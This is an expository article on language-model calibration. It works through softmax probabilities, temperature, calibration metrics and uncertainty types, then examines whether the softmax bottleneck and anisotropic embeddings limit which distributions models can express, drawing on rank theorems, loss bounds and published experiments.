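# The softmax bottleneck, anisotropic embeddings and the calibration of language models

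## How a language model produces probabilities and what calibration means

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can output, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. The program writes by drawing one token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

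The last step of this computation turns a vector of a few thousand numbers into a probability for every token in a much larger vocabulary, so the model cannot produce some sets of probabilities. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck. The vectors involved also tend to cluster around a few directions, a property known as anisotropy. Users complain that a language model can sound sure and be wrong. The missing property is calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a model gives and how often the predicted outcomes occur. Testing whether the bottleneck and anisotropy cause this problem requires some definitions.

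### From a context to a probability

A model passes the context (all the tokens so far) through many layers and ends with a single vector, the hidden state *h*, whose length *D* is called the hidden size. The output matrix *W* has one row of *D* numbers for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary. To compute a token's score, called its logit, the model multiplies the token's row by *h* entry by entry and adds up the products. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) point out that new architectures keep changing the layers before this step but not the step itself. The widest output layer in their experiments had a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152, so its output matrix had about 200 million numbers.

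Logits can be any size and can be negative. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\exp(w_v \cdot h)}{\sum_{u} \exp(w_u \cdot h)}$$

Here $w_v$ is the row of *W* for token *v*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, a toy model with a three-token vocabulary and a hidden size of 2 might map the context "For breakfast she had" to the hidden state (2, 1).

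| Token | Row of *W* | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | At temperature 2 | At temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toast | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.506 | 0.867 |
| eggs | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.307 | 0.117 |
| porridge | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.186 | 0.016 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three would leave every probability unchanged, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always about 2.72 times as likely. Every token gets a probability above zero.

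### Temperature and log loss

The last two columns show the effect of temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. At temperature 2 the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the distribution flattens. At 0.5 they become 4, 2 and 0, and it sharpens. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, rises steadily with temperature. The probabilities approach equality at very high temperatures, and nearly all the probability goes to the top token at very low ones, but the order of the tokens never changes. Mattei and Loureiro warn that their entropy result, which concerns a single prediction, need not carry over to the diversity of whole generated texts.

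Training usually scores the probabilities with log loss, also called cross-entropy. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. At temperature 1, the toy model's loss is 0.41 if the next token is "toast", 1.41 if it is "eggs" and 2.41 if it is "porridge".

Suppose that in contexts like this one people really write "toast" half the time, "eggs" 30% of the time and "porridge" 20%. The average loss is then 1.108 at temperature 1, 1.543 at temperature 0.5 and 1.030 at temperature 2. Predicting the true frequencies would also give 1.030, differing only in the fourth decimal place, and no prediction can have a lower average loss. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) relies on the general result that, on average, only the true distribution minimises log loss. Statisticians call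 a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Ordinary training therefore already pushes a model towards correct probabilities, so we need to explain why a model would have bad ones.

Changing the temperature cannot change the order of the model's probabilities. If the true frequencies had been 50, 20 and 30, with porridge ahead of eggs, no temperature could have matched them.

### Calibration of the top answer and of everything else

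Guo and colleagues define calibration for the top answer, the one to which the model gives the highest probability. That probability is the model's confidence. Among 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right, and the same should hold at every other level:

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.8 always misses by 0.2 or 0.8. Calibration is also separate from accuracy. A model that guesses at random on a four-option exam, with 25% confidence in each answer, is perfectly calibrated even though it is right only about a quarter of the time.

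A language model, however, gives a whole distribution, of which the top answer is only one entry. Full calibration requires all the entries to be right together. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) uses the example of the prediction (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Over all inputs that receive exactly this prediction, the three outcomes must occur 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. A breakfast model that always predicts 50%, 30% and 20% when the true frequencies are 50%, 20% and 30% is calibrated for its top answer but not fully calibrated. The difference can matter a good deal, for example when a safety decision depends on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences (Lane, 2025, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*).

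Full calibration is also close to untestable for a language model. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of examples needed to tell a fully calibrated predictor from a badly miscalibrated one grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, and a language model has tens of thousands. One weaker version checks each token separately, for example whether "eggs" comes next 10% of the time when the model gives it a probability of 10%. *Full-ECE* (2024) gives the usual error measure for this version, an average over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Because a model's probabilities sum to one, that average can never exceed 2/*V* for a vocabulary of *V* tokens, or about 0.00004 when *V* is 49,152, so a tiny value is not evidence of good calibration. Another weaker version checks only the few most probable tokens.

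### Expected calibration error by hand

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here are ten predictions in two bins.

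| Bin | Confidences of right answers | Confidences of wrong answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.40 | 2 of 4 = 0.50 | 0.10 |
| above 0.5 | 0.70, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.80 | 4 of 6 = 0.67 | 0.13 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.133 = 0.12. The model is a little underconfident when it is unsure and overconfident when it is sure. Put all ten predictions in one bin and these errors partly cancel: average confidence is 0.64, accuracy is 0.60, and the ECE falls to 0.04. Nothing about the model has changed. (Ten predictions are far too few in practice, since even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap by chance.)

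A worse problem is that ECE can be zero when the confidences are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. This happens if every confidence is replaced with 0.60, the overall accuracy. Two other measures, the Brier score and AUROC, get worse after this replacement. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Like log loss, it is a proper scoring rule, and lower is better. It rises from 0.198 to 0.240. AUROC is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. It falls from 0.77 to 0.50, which is chance level.

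Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found the same thing in a simulation with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. A constant guess of 0.5 scored an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. A second estimator, which used the difficulty of each question and ignored the answer it was supposed to rate, scored an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. So a confidence score can do well on both ECE and AUROC without reflecting anything about the particular answer.

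Few developers publish any of these numbers. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Uncertainty from the world and uncertainty from ignorance

A model's uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the example of a fair coin flip, where no further data or context would justify a better forecast than 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information can reduce it.

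Suppose a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which. The right probability of heads on its first flip is 0.5, the same as for the fair coin. After that flip, every later result of the trick coin is known, while the fair coin is as uncertain as before. A single next-token probability does not distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty, and neither does ECE. A user might want to look something up when the uncertainty is like the trick coin's and accept the risk when it is like the fair coin's.

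The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is not always clear. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner with two candidate models left that contradict each other. One school of thought says epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here because the models disagree completely, while another says it is close to its minimum because only two remain. They also discuss model bias, a kind of error that fits neither category well. For example, a straight line fitted to curved data will leave some error however much data there is, but a more flexible model would remove it. If the softmax bottleneck distorts a model's probabilities, that distortion is a form of model bias, because more text would not remove it but a different output layer might.

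### Four places to read a model's uncertainty

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is its next-token distribution. This works well when the answer is a single token, such as the letter in a multiple-choice question. In free text, the distribution mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model that puts nearly all its probability on answers naming Paris as the capital of France may still split that probability between starting with "Paris" and starting with "It's".

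The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.43. The product shrinks with every added token, so researchers often use the geometric mean, here 0.76, to make long and short answers comparable. This score is no longer the probability of the answer, and it is not guaranteed to behave like a probability of being correct. It also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the preceding text. Across five models and four sets of questions, the average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

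Repeated sampling can measure a model's confidence in an answer regardless of how the answer is worded. One can ask the model the same question ten times at temperature 1 and group the answers by meaning. If seven of the ten answers name Canberra, in whatever words, the confidence in Canberra is 0.7. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to group the answers, and calls a model semantically calibrated when these frequencies match its accuracy. Repeated sampling takes extra computation, and its estimates are noisy. With ten samples and a true frequency of 0.7, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.14.

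The last method is to ask the model how confident it is. Verbalized confidence is a probability or a degree of certainty that the model writes out, such as "I am 80% sure". Like sampling, this method requires only the model's text, which is often all that a user gets. The two methods based on token probabilities require access to those probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also sorts methods by whether they need such access.

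These four readings can differ. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated statements about its confidence, or the reverse. All four pass through the same output matrix, but a model only has to give the right digits the highest logits to write "80%", whereas it has to get fifty logits right at once to spread probability correctly over fifty plausible next words. A bottleneck would more plausibly affect the second task.

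### The claim and how to test it

The strongest form of the claim is that a narrow output layer and crowded embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens and contexts) prevent a language model from expressing the uncertainty it should have, no matter how much data it sees or how good its other layers are. Serious sources support each part. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) argued that a standard softmax model "does not have enough capacity to model natural language". *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) argued that one hidden state cannot produce every distribution over next words, whatever the size of the model. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still lists the bottleneck as a known limit on both training and what a model can represent. On crowding, *Anisotropy Is Inherent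 to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) describes hidden representations that all lie at small angles to one another.

The toy model illustrates why crowding might hurt. If we change the row for "porridge" to (0, 0.9), almost a copy of the row for "eggs", the two logits rise and fall together. To make eggs ten times as likely as porridge, the second entry of the hidden state then has to grow from 1 to about 23, which is awkward but still possible.

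There are two reasons to doubt that the softmax bottleneck explains poor calibration. First, Godey and Artzi prove that a hidden size of 2 is enough to give the top token its correct probability, to any precision, with a vocabulary of any size. The usual ECE uses only that probability. Second, the common complaint is that models are overconfident, but a small hidden size may have the opposite effect. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) ties confidence directly to hidden size and vocabulary size, and concludes that a small hidden size keeps a model from becoming overconfident.

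The claim is really a chain of several claims, and it can break at any link. The checks run in this order:

1. Work out which distributions the output layer cannot represent. If real text never calls for them, the claim fails immediately.
2. See whether the limit reaches the likely tokens. Errors among words with a one-in-a-million chance would hardly affect anyone's trust in an answer.
3. Find out whether the output layer slows learning, since training may never reach a distribution that the layer could represent.
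4. Measure the anisotropy, then remove it and look at the output probabilities. If they stay the same, the crowding was harmless.
5. Test the calibration of real models, both base models, trained only to predict text, and post-trained ones, which have gone through further training to follow instructions. Good calibration in a base model would show that a narrow output layer is compatible with it.
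6. Trace what sets the level of confidence. The claim predicts that calibration gets worse as the hidden size shrinks relative to the vocabulary. If it changes with post-training while both sizes stay fixed, something else is at work.
7. Compare stated confidence with what the hidden state contains. If a small classifier trained on hidden states can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own statements do, the information was present before the output layer, and the fault lies in that layer or in what the model has learned to write.
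8. Try the fixes. Where a single temperature repairs the probabilities, the width of the output layer was not the obstacle. A repair that only a different output layer can deliver would be the best evidence for the claim.

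## Working out which distributions the output layer cannot represent

The logits are a linear function of the *D*-dimensional hidden state, so they can vary in only *D* independent directions, however large the vocabulary is. The output matrix cannot represent a distribution that requires logits outside the span of these directions. The model's probabilities therefore satisfy a set of equations, fixed by the output matrix, in every context.

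### Equations that every output satisfies

Call the denominator of the softmax *Z*. The log probability of token *v* is then $w_v \cdot h - \log Z$. Give every token a coefficient $c_v$, multiply each log probability by its coefficient and add up the results:

$$\sum_v c_v \log p_v = (W^\top c)\cdot h \;-\; \log Z \sum_v c_v$$

Now choose the coefficients so that $W^\top c = 0$ and so that they sum to zero. Both terms on the right vanish, whatever the hidden state is, which leaves

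$$\sum_v c_v \log p_v = 0$$

The smallest interesting case has a hidden size of 1 and three tokens whose rows in *W* are the single numbers −1, 0 and 1. A hidden state *h* gives them the logits −*h*, 0 and *h*. The coefficients (1, −2, 1) meet both conditions, since −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. So log *p*₁ − 2 log *p*₂ + log *p*₃ = 0, or

$$p_1\,p_3 = p_2^2$$

With *h* = 1 the probabilities are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The product of the first and third is 0.060, and so is the square of the second. No hidden state can produce the distribution (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), because 0.45 × 0.45 is 0.2025 and 0.10 squared is 0.01. In this model the middle token can never be less likely than both of the others or get more than a third of the probability. Changing the temperature does not help, because dividing all the logits by 2 has the same effect as halving the hidden state.

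The condition $W^\top c = 0$ is *D* equations in *V* unknowns, and requiring the coefficients to sum to zero adds one more. This leaves at least *V* − *D* − 1 independent solutions, each of which gives an equation that every distribution the model produces must satisfy. The breakfast model had three tokens and a hidden size of 2, so this number was zero, and with the right hidden state it could have produced any distribution over its three words. For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, there are at least 124,159 independent equations.

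Anyone with access to a model's weights can check this. Godey and Artzi used a QR decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix, to compute the vectors *c* with $W^\top c = 0$ for a different purpose. Adding a column of ones to *W* beforehand also makes the entries of each *c* sum to zero. The last *V* − *D* − 1 columns of the resulting square matrix are then valid sets of coefficients. If the entries of any one of these columns are multiplied by the corresponding log probabilities that the model gives in any context, the products should sum to zero, up to rounding error.

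Most of these equations involve many tokens. For any *D* + 2 tokens, at least one equation involves only those tokens, because *D* + 1 conditions are too few to force all *D* + 2 coefficients to be zero. With a hidden size of 4,096, that means 4,098 tokens. Smaller groups usually have no such equation, unless their rows happen to be affinely dependent.

### The rank theorem

The model learns the output matrix, so its rows need not be −1, 0 and 1. With the rows 1, 0 and 1, a hidden state of ln 4.5 ≈ 1.504 gives exactly (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), but the first and third tokens then have equal probabilities in every context. For any single distribution, some output matrix can produce it, but all contexts have to share the same matrix.

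Yang and colleagues state this as a theorem and prove it in five steps. They define a table *A* with one row for each of *N* contexts and one column for each token. Each entry is the logarithm of the token's true probability in that context. They assume that no true probability is zero, so that the logarithms exist. The theorem is about the rank of this table, which is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others.

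1. Because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, two rows of logits give the same probabilities exactly when they differ by a constant. The logit tables that reproduce the truth are therefore exactly those made by adding some constant to each row of *A*. Call any such table *A′*.
2. These constants hardly affect the rank. Each row of *A′* is a row of *A* plus a multiple of a row of ones, so the independent rows of *A* together with that one extra row are enough to build all of *A′*. The same argument works in reverse, so the two ranks differ by at most 1.
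3. The model's own logit table is the product $HW^\top$, where *H* stacks the hidden states for all the contexts. Every row of this table is a weighted sum of the *D* columns of *W*, so its rank is at most *D*.
4. If the model is right in every context, its logit table is one of the tables *A′*. That table then has rank at most *D*, and *A* has rank at most *D* + 1.
5. So if *D* is smaller than the rank of *A* minus 1, the model must give a wrong distribution in at least one context.

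In an example with three contexts and three tokens, a different token has a probability of 10% in each context, and the other two have 45% each. The table of log probabilities has rank 3, so a model with a hidden size of 1 must get at least one context wrong, whatever output rows it learns. A hidden size of 2 is enough to represent all three distributions.

The proof does not depend on how the model computes its hidden states, so improving the earlier layers cannot remove the limit. The limit also applies to a language with infinitely many contexts, because the theorem applies to any finite set of them. Yang and colleagues also prove a converse. If *D* is at least the smallest rank among the tables *A′*, and the earlier layers can compute any function of the context, then some setting of the weights makes every distribution correct.

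### How large the error has to be

Tiny changes to a table can greatly change its rank. Adding random noise of about a billionth to each entry of a rank-10 table will almost certainly give it full rank, yet the original table still gives practically the same probabilities. An error in the ninth decimal place of one probability in one context would be enough to satisfy the theorem. The theorem does not show how large the error is, which contexts it occurs in, or whether it affects tokens that anyone would expect to see.

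A finer tool is the list of a table's singular values. Any table is a sum of simple tables of rank 1, and when these pieces are chosen to be perpendicular to one another, the singular values are their sizes, in descending order. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*, use them to put a floor under the error. If $\hat{A}$ is the model's table of log probabilities, then

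$$\|A - \hat{A}\|^2 \;\geq\; \sigma_{D+2}^2 + \sigma_{D+3}^2 + \dots + \sigma_V^2$$

The left side is the total squared error over all contexts and tokens. The printed version has a square root on the right, which is correct only if the left side is not squared. The sum starts at *D* + 2 because the row constants can add 1 to the rank. If the singular values from that point on are tiny, the error can be tiny too.

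Ganea and colleagues criticize this measure for putting most of its weight on improbable tokens. Giving a token half its true probability adds 0.48 to the total, whether the true probability is 0.4 or one in a million. In a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens, nearly all are improbable in any given context, so a model can predict well and still have a large squared error.

They therefore ask a second question: what is the lowest log loss that the model can reach? Their answer concerns a single context and a fixed output matrix, with complete freedom to choose the hidden state. Write $P^*$ for the true distribution, $Q_h$ for the model's distribution and *R* for any distribution over the same tokens. Then

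$$\min_h \,\text{loss}(P^*, Q_h) \;=\; \max_R \,\text{entropy}(R) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_v R(v)\,w_v = \sum_v P^*(v)\,w_v$$

The output layer's best approximation to the true distribution is the highest-entropy distribution with the same average token row. That entropy is the lowest loss the layer can achieve.

The proof uses the fact that logits are linear in the token rows, so the loss depends on the true distribution only through its average row. For a given hidden state, any distribution *R* with the same average row therefore gives the same loss as the true distribution. The loss on *R* is at least the entropy of *R*, so the lowest possible loss is at least the largest entropy of any such *R*. The distribution with the largest entropy has the softmax form, so some hidden state produces it and reaches this bound.

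In the three-token model with rows −1, 0 and 1, the impossible distribution (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) has an average row of 0. The distributions with that average have the form (*a*, 1 − 2*a*, *a*), and the most spread out of them gives each token a third. The best possible loss is therefore log 3, or 1.099, while predicting the true frequencies would give 0.949. The bottleneck adds 0.150 to the loss, and the middle token gets 33% when it should have 10%. If each row gets a second number, so that the rows are (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the hidden state (0, −1.504) gives exactly the right probabilities. Each extra column of *W* adds a condition on *R*, so the lowest loss falls or stays the same as the hidden size grows.

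The theorem has two consequences for calibration, although Ganea and colleagues do not discuss the subject. The true distribution always has the right average row, so it is one of the candidates for *R*. The best distribution that the model can reach therefore has at least as much entropy as the truth. Taken alone, the bottleneck makes predictions too flat, not overconfident. (Single tokens can still come out too high, as the middle one does in the example.)

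The best reachable distribution also has an entropy equal to its actual loss, where entropy is the loss it would have if its own probabilities were correct. In the example both are 1.099. So a model that always found the best hidden state would give many tokens the wrong probabilities, but its confidence, measured by entropy, would be neither too high nor too low on average. A real network does not always find the best hidden state, and this can make it overconfident. That would be a failure of the layers that compute the hidden state or of their training, and a wider output layer would not necessarily fix it.

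### Evidence on whether language is high-rank

The theorem matters only if the true table has a high rank, which nobody can compute without knowing the true probabilities. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that natural language has a high rank. They argue that small changes of context have specific effects on the next word. After "north", for example, the next word is likely to be "korea" or "korean" in an article on international politics but not in a textbook on American domestic history. They also argue that if the rank were low, people could build every meaning by adding and subtracting a few hundred basic ones. They say linguistics has found no such set.

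Neither argument for a high rank is very strong. Context can change predictions a great deal within a few thousand directions, and those directions need not correspond to meanings that a linguist would recognise. The experiments in "Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" are better evidence. They compared an ordinary softmax with a mixture of several softmaxes, which can produce tables of high rank, on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The ordinary model's table had an estimated rank of 400, equal to the length of its word vectors. As the number of softmaxes in the mixture rose from 3 to 15, the estimated rank of its table rose from 6,467 to 9,981, and its perplexity on new text (the exponential of the log loss, so lower is better) fell from 58.62 to 55.97.

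"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" also tests a model that has no bottleneck because it predicts single characters, and its vocabulary of a few dozen is far smaller than its hidden size. The mixture of softmaxes brought no improvement there, with 1.49 bits per character for both it and the ordinary softmax. This fits well with the hypothesis that the mixture helps word-level models by removing the bottleneck. However, characters differ from words in more than vocabulary size, and the mixture might help with words for some other reason.

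Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021), in *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, tested whether rank was the cause. They compared the ordinary softmax with the mixture and with three methods that pass each logit through a curve before the softmax. Two of these, SigSoftmax and their own generalised version of it, use a curve fixed in advance. The third is the method of Ganea and colleagues, in which the model learns the curve. Parthiban and colleagues trained each model 11 times on the Penn Treebank, with these average results:

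| Output layer | Rank of the log probability table | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 402 | 57.08 |
| SigSoftmax | 5,113 | 57.05 |
| Generalised SigSoftmax | 8,904 | 57.00 |
| Learned curve | 496 | 56.80 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 9,981 | 54.91 |

Raising the rank from 402 to 8,904 made no statistically significant difference, while the learned curve gave a small but significant improvement and barely raised the rank. Parthiban and colleagues conclude that a high rank is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for better perplexity. When they varied the fixed curve to produce many different ranks, the correlation between rank and performance was about 0.5. Without the outliers, it fell to 0.24 on the Penn Treebank and 0.21 on a second collection of text. They suspect that part of the mixture's advantage comes from its training settings.

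Rank is a poor guide here for a geometrical reason. Applying a nonlinear function to the logits bends the surface of reachable distributions, and a bent surface can extend in many more directions than a flat one, so a table of points on it will have a high rank. But *D* numbers still determine every distribution, so the surface has no more dimensions than before and still misses almost all of the space around it. The experiments therefore show that a high-rank table is not evidence that a model can match language better, but they do not show that language is low-rank. Both sets of experiments also used small recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and the mixture's whole advantage in the results table is 0.039 in log loss.

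### The low-rank structure of whole sequences

More recent evidence comes from larger models and longer stretches of text. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026; first released in October 2025) builds a much wider table. Each row represents an opening piece of text, called a history. Each column pairs a possible continuation, called a future, with one token that might follow it. The entry is the token's logit after the history and the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. A row therefore describes how one opening affects predictions at many later points.

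The softmax bottleneck does not force this table to have a low rank. The logits for any single future come from one output matrix, so the columns for that future have rank at most *D*. But the model computes a new hidden state for every pair of history and future, and these states need not be related in a simple way. Even with a hidden size of 1, the hidden state could vary freely from pair to pair, so the rank of the whole table could grow with the number of histories and futures.

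In practice the table is close to low-rank. Golowich and colleagues took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia, kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future and computed the table's singular values. The *i*th largest was roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. The exponent α was between 0.536 and 0.573 in five trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and 0.374 in one of these models before training.

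If the singular values decay with an exponent above 0.5, the sum of their squares stays bounded as the table grows, so a fixed rank is enough to reach a given relative accuracy. Below 0.5, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the table. The exponent is above 0.5 in the trained models but not in the untrained one, which means that the structure comes from learning.

The structure can also be used to generate text. Golowich and colleagues expressed the row for a target prompt as a weighted sum of the rows for 40,000 other histories. They then generated a continuation of the target by combining the model's logits for those histories, without showing the model the target at that stage. Over 15 tokens, the KL divergence from the model's real predictions (the extra log loss from using one distribution in place of another) was 2.85. An earlier checkpoint of the same model, from the end of its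 first stage of training, scored 6.46. Even with histories and futures made of scrambled words, the method scored 4.95 and the checkpoint 6.55.

These results count against the argument that no small set of basic directions could underlie language. A modest number of directions captures much of what a model predicts. The main directions also overlap far more than expected by chance between models with different designs and vocabularies, so they probably reflect the text and not just one architecture.

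But the exponents are barely above 0.5, so "close to low-rank" is a weaker description than it sounds. If the fitted law held for a table of unlimited size, halving the remaining error would require about 13,000 times the rank at α = 0.573 and about 230 million times the rank at α = 0.536. Golowich and colleagues also note that the exponent tends to decrease slightly, towards 0.5, as they add histories and futures. A follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, December 2025), measured the average error in the logits of a model with 1 billion parameters and found that it fell as the rank to the power −0.1. At that rate, going from rank 5 to rank 500 removes only 37% of the error.

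All these measurements also describe models rather than language. Every model in the experiments has an ordinary output layer, which limits the rank of its next-token predictions to about *D*. If human text contains finer distinctions that such a layer cannot express, these tables would not show them.

The high-rank hypothesis therefore still holds literally, because a power law never reaches zero and the true table very probably has a rank far above any practical hidden size. But high rank alone no longer tells us much, since a table with a few strong directions and a long, weak tail also has a high rank. For calibration, the important quantity is the log loss from the tail beyond the first *D* directions, which depends on whether the tail changes the probabilities of likely tokens or only those of the many tokens that almost never occur.

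## Checking whether the limit affects the likely tokens

One well-known argument holds that the bottleneck does distort the probabilities of likely tokens.

### Four words in a parallelogram

Chang and McCallum describe a jester who debates whether to bow first to the woman or to the king. The sentence breaks off at "the jester decided on the", so the next word should be "woman" or "king", with a probability of about 40% each. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, may instead favour one of them and put "queen" second. In their slides, Chang and McCallum show it giving 50% to "woman", 20% to "queen" and 10% to "man". (The diagram in the paper has different numbers, with "king" first, so both sets may be illustrations and not measurements.)

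They blame the geometry of the output matrix. Contexts that favour "queen" over "king" also tend to favour "woman" over "man" by a similar factor, so training pushes the rows for the four words towards a parallelogram, in which king + woman = queen + man. Multiplying both sides by the hidden state shows that the logits of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man". The softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

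$$p(\text{king})\,p(\text{woman}) = p(\text{queen})\,p(\text{man})$$

Every narrow output matrix imposes constraint equations like this one, but this one involves only four tokens, all common words. If "king" and "woman" have probability 0.4 each, the left side is 0.16. The other two words share at most 0.2, so the right side is at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the equation can't hold. The model also can't rank "king" and "woman" first and second, because their logits would then have a larger sum than the other two, and the equation requires the sums to be equal. If "king" and "woman" are equally likely, neither can get more than 25%.

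Suppose the true probabilities are 40% each for "king" and "woman" and 10% each for "queen" and "man". By the theorem of Ganea and colleagues, the best prediction is then 25% for every word. This gives the royal words and the male words their correct totals of 50% each, but it loses the information that the royal person is probably male, which raises the log loss by 0.193. A larger hidden size does not help if the four word embeddings still form a parallelogram in the larger space, so Chang and McCallum conclude that widening the model may not remove the bottleneck.

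Their general theorem extends beyond analogies to any group of words whose rows are linearly dependent and lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Every such group has a subset whose logits can never all be positive and higher than those of the group's other words.

Real parallelograms are only approximate, however. If ε is the vector by which king + woman differs from queen + man, the equation becomes

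$$\frac{p(\text{king})\,p(\text{woman})}{p(\text{queen})\,p(\text{man})} = \exp(h\cdot\varepsilon)$$

Chang and McCallum give an example in which ε has length 0.01 and the hidden state has length 20. The exponent is then at most 0.2 and the ratio at most 1.22, while the 40-40-10-10 distribution needs a ratio of 16. A hidden state of the same length could reach that ratio if ε had length 0.14 or more and pointed in a direction that the hidden state can follow. The argument therefore depends on how exact the parallelograms are in trained models.

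Chang and McCallum measured how close groups of rows come to linear dependence in three GPT models and two T5 models, the largest with 11 billion parameters. Rows for analogous or similar words were closer to dependence than rows for random words. Larger models were not consistently better. Compared with the smallest GPT-2, the rows of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, were farther from dependence for analogous words but closer to it for similar words.

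### GPT-2 on ambiguous sentences

To test the theory, Chang and McCallum took groups of four words from a standard analogy collection and wrote sentences that mention two of the four and could continue with either. In one sentence, the speaker has visited Paris and Germany and loves one of the places more. Paris and Germany are opposite corners of a parallelogram whose other corners are France and Berlin, so this choice should be hard for an ordinary softmax. A choice between adjacent corners, such as "king" and "queen", should be easier because even an exact parallelogram allows it.

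They trained the smallest GPT-2, with a hidden size of 768, for ten passes over 122,000 such sentences and tested it on pairs of words that it had not seen in training. They froze the output matrix, because otherwise the model could have memorised the training pairs. The comparison model used a mixture of three softmaxes, each with its own vector computed from the hidden state. These are the perplexities on the test pairs:

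| Type of analogy | Opposite corners, softmax | Opposite corners, mixture | Adjacent corners, softmax | Adjacent corners, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | 3.30 | 2.18 | 2.42 | 2.26 |
| World capitals | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 1.70 |
| City and state | 2.25 | 1.85 | 2.26 | 2.04 |
| Family | 2.95 | 2.82 | 2.38 | 2.27 |

For an even choice between two single tokens, the best possible perplexity is 2. Some scores are lower, presumably because longer names span several tokens and the later ones are easy to guess. In all the geographical groups, the mixture helped more with opposite corners than with adjacent ones, as the theory predicts. In the family group, which contains "king" and "queen", the relative improvement was small and about the same for opposite and adjacent corners.

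Chang and McCallum also continued training GPT-2 on ordinary text with a richer output layer, which combines several softmaxes and draws on several hidden states. Compared with an ordinary softmax, this layer lowered the smallest model's perplexity from 18.72 to 18.29 on web text and from 24.06 to 23.45 on Wikipedia. These are reductions of 0.023 and 0.026 in log loss. The reduction on Wikipedia was 0.100 in contexts where the new layer predicted several separate groups of words and 0.022 elsewhere, which fits the theory. But such contexts made up only 6% of Wikipedia and 10% of the web text, and they accounted for about a quarter of the total reduction on each. The rest must have other causes, such as the extra hidden states.

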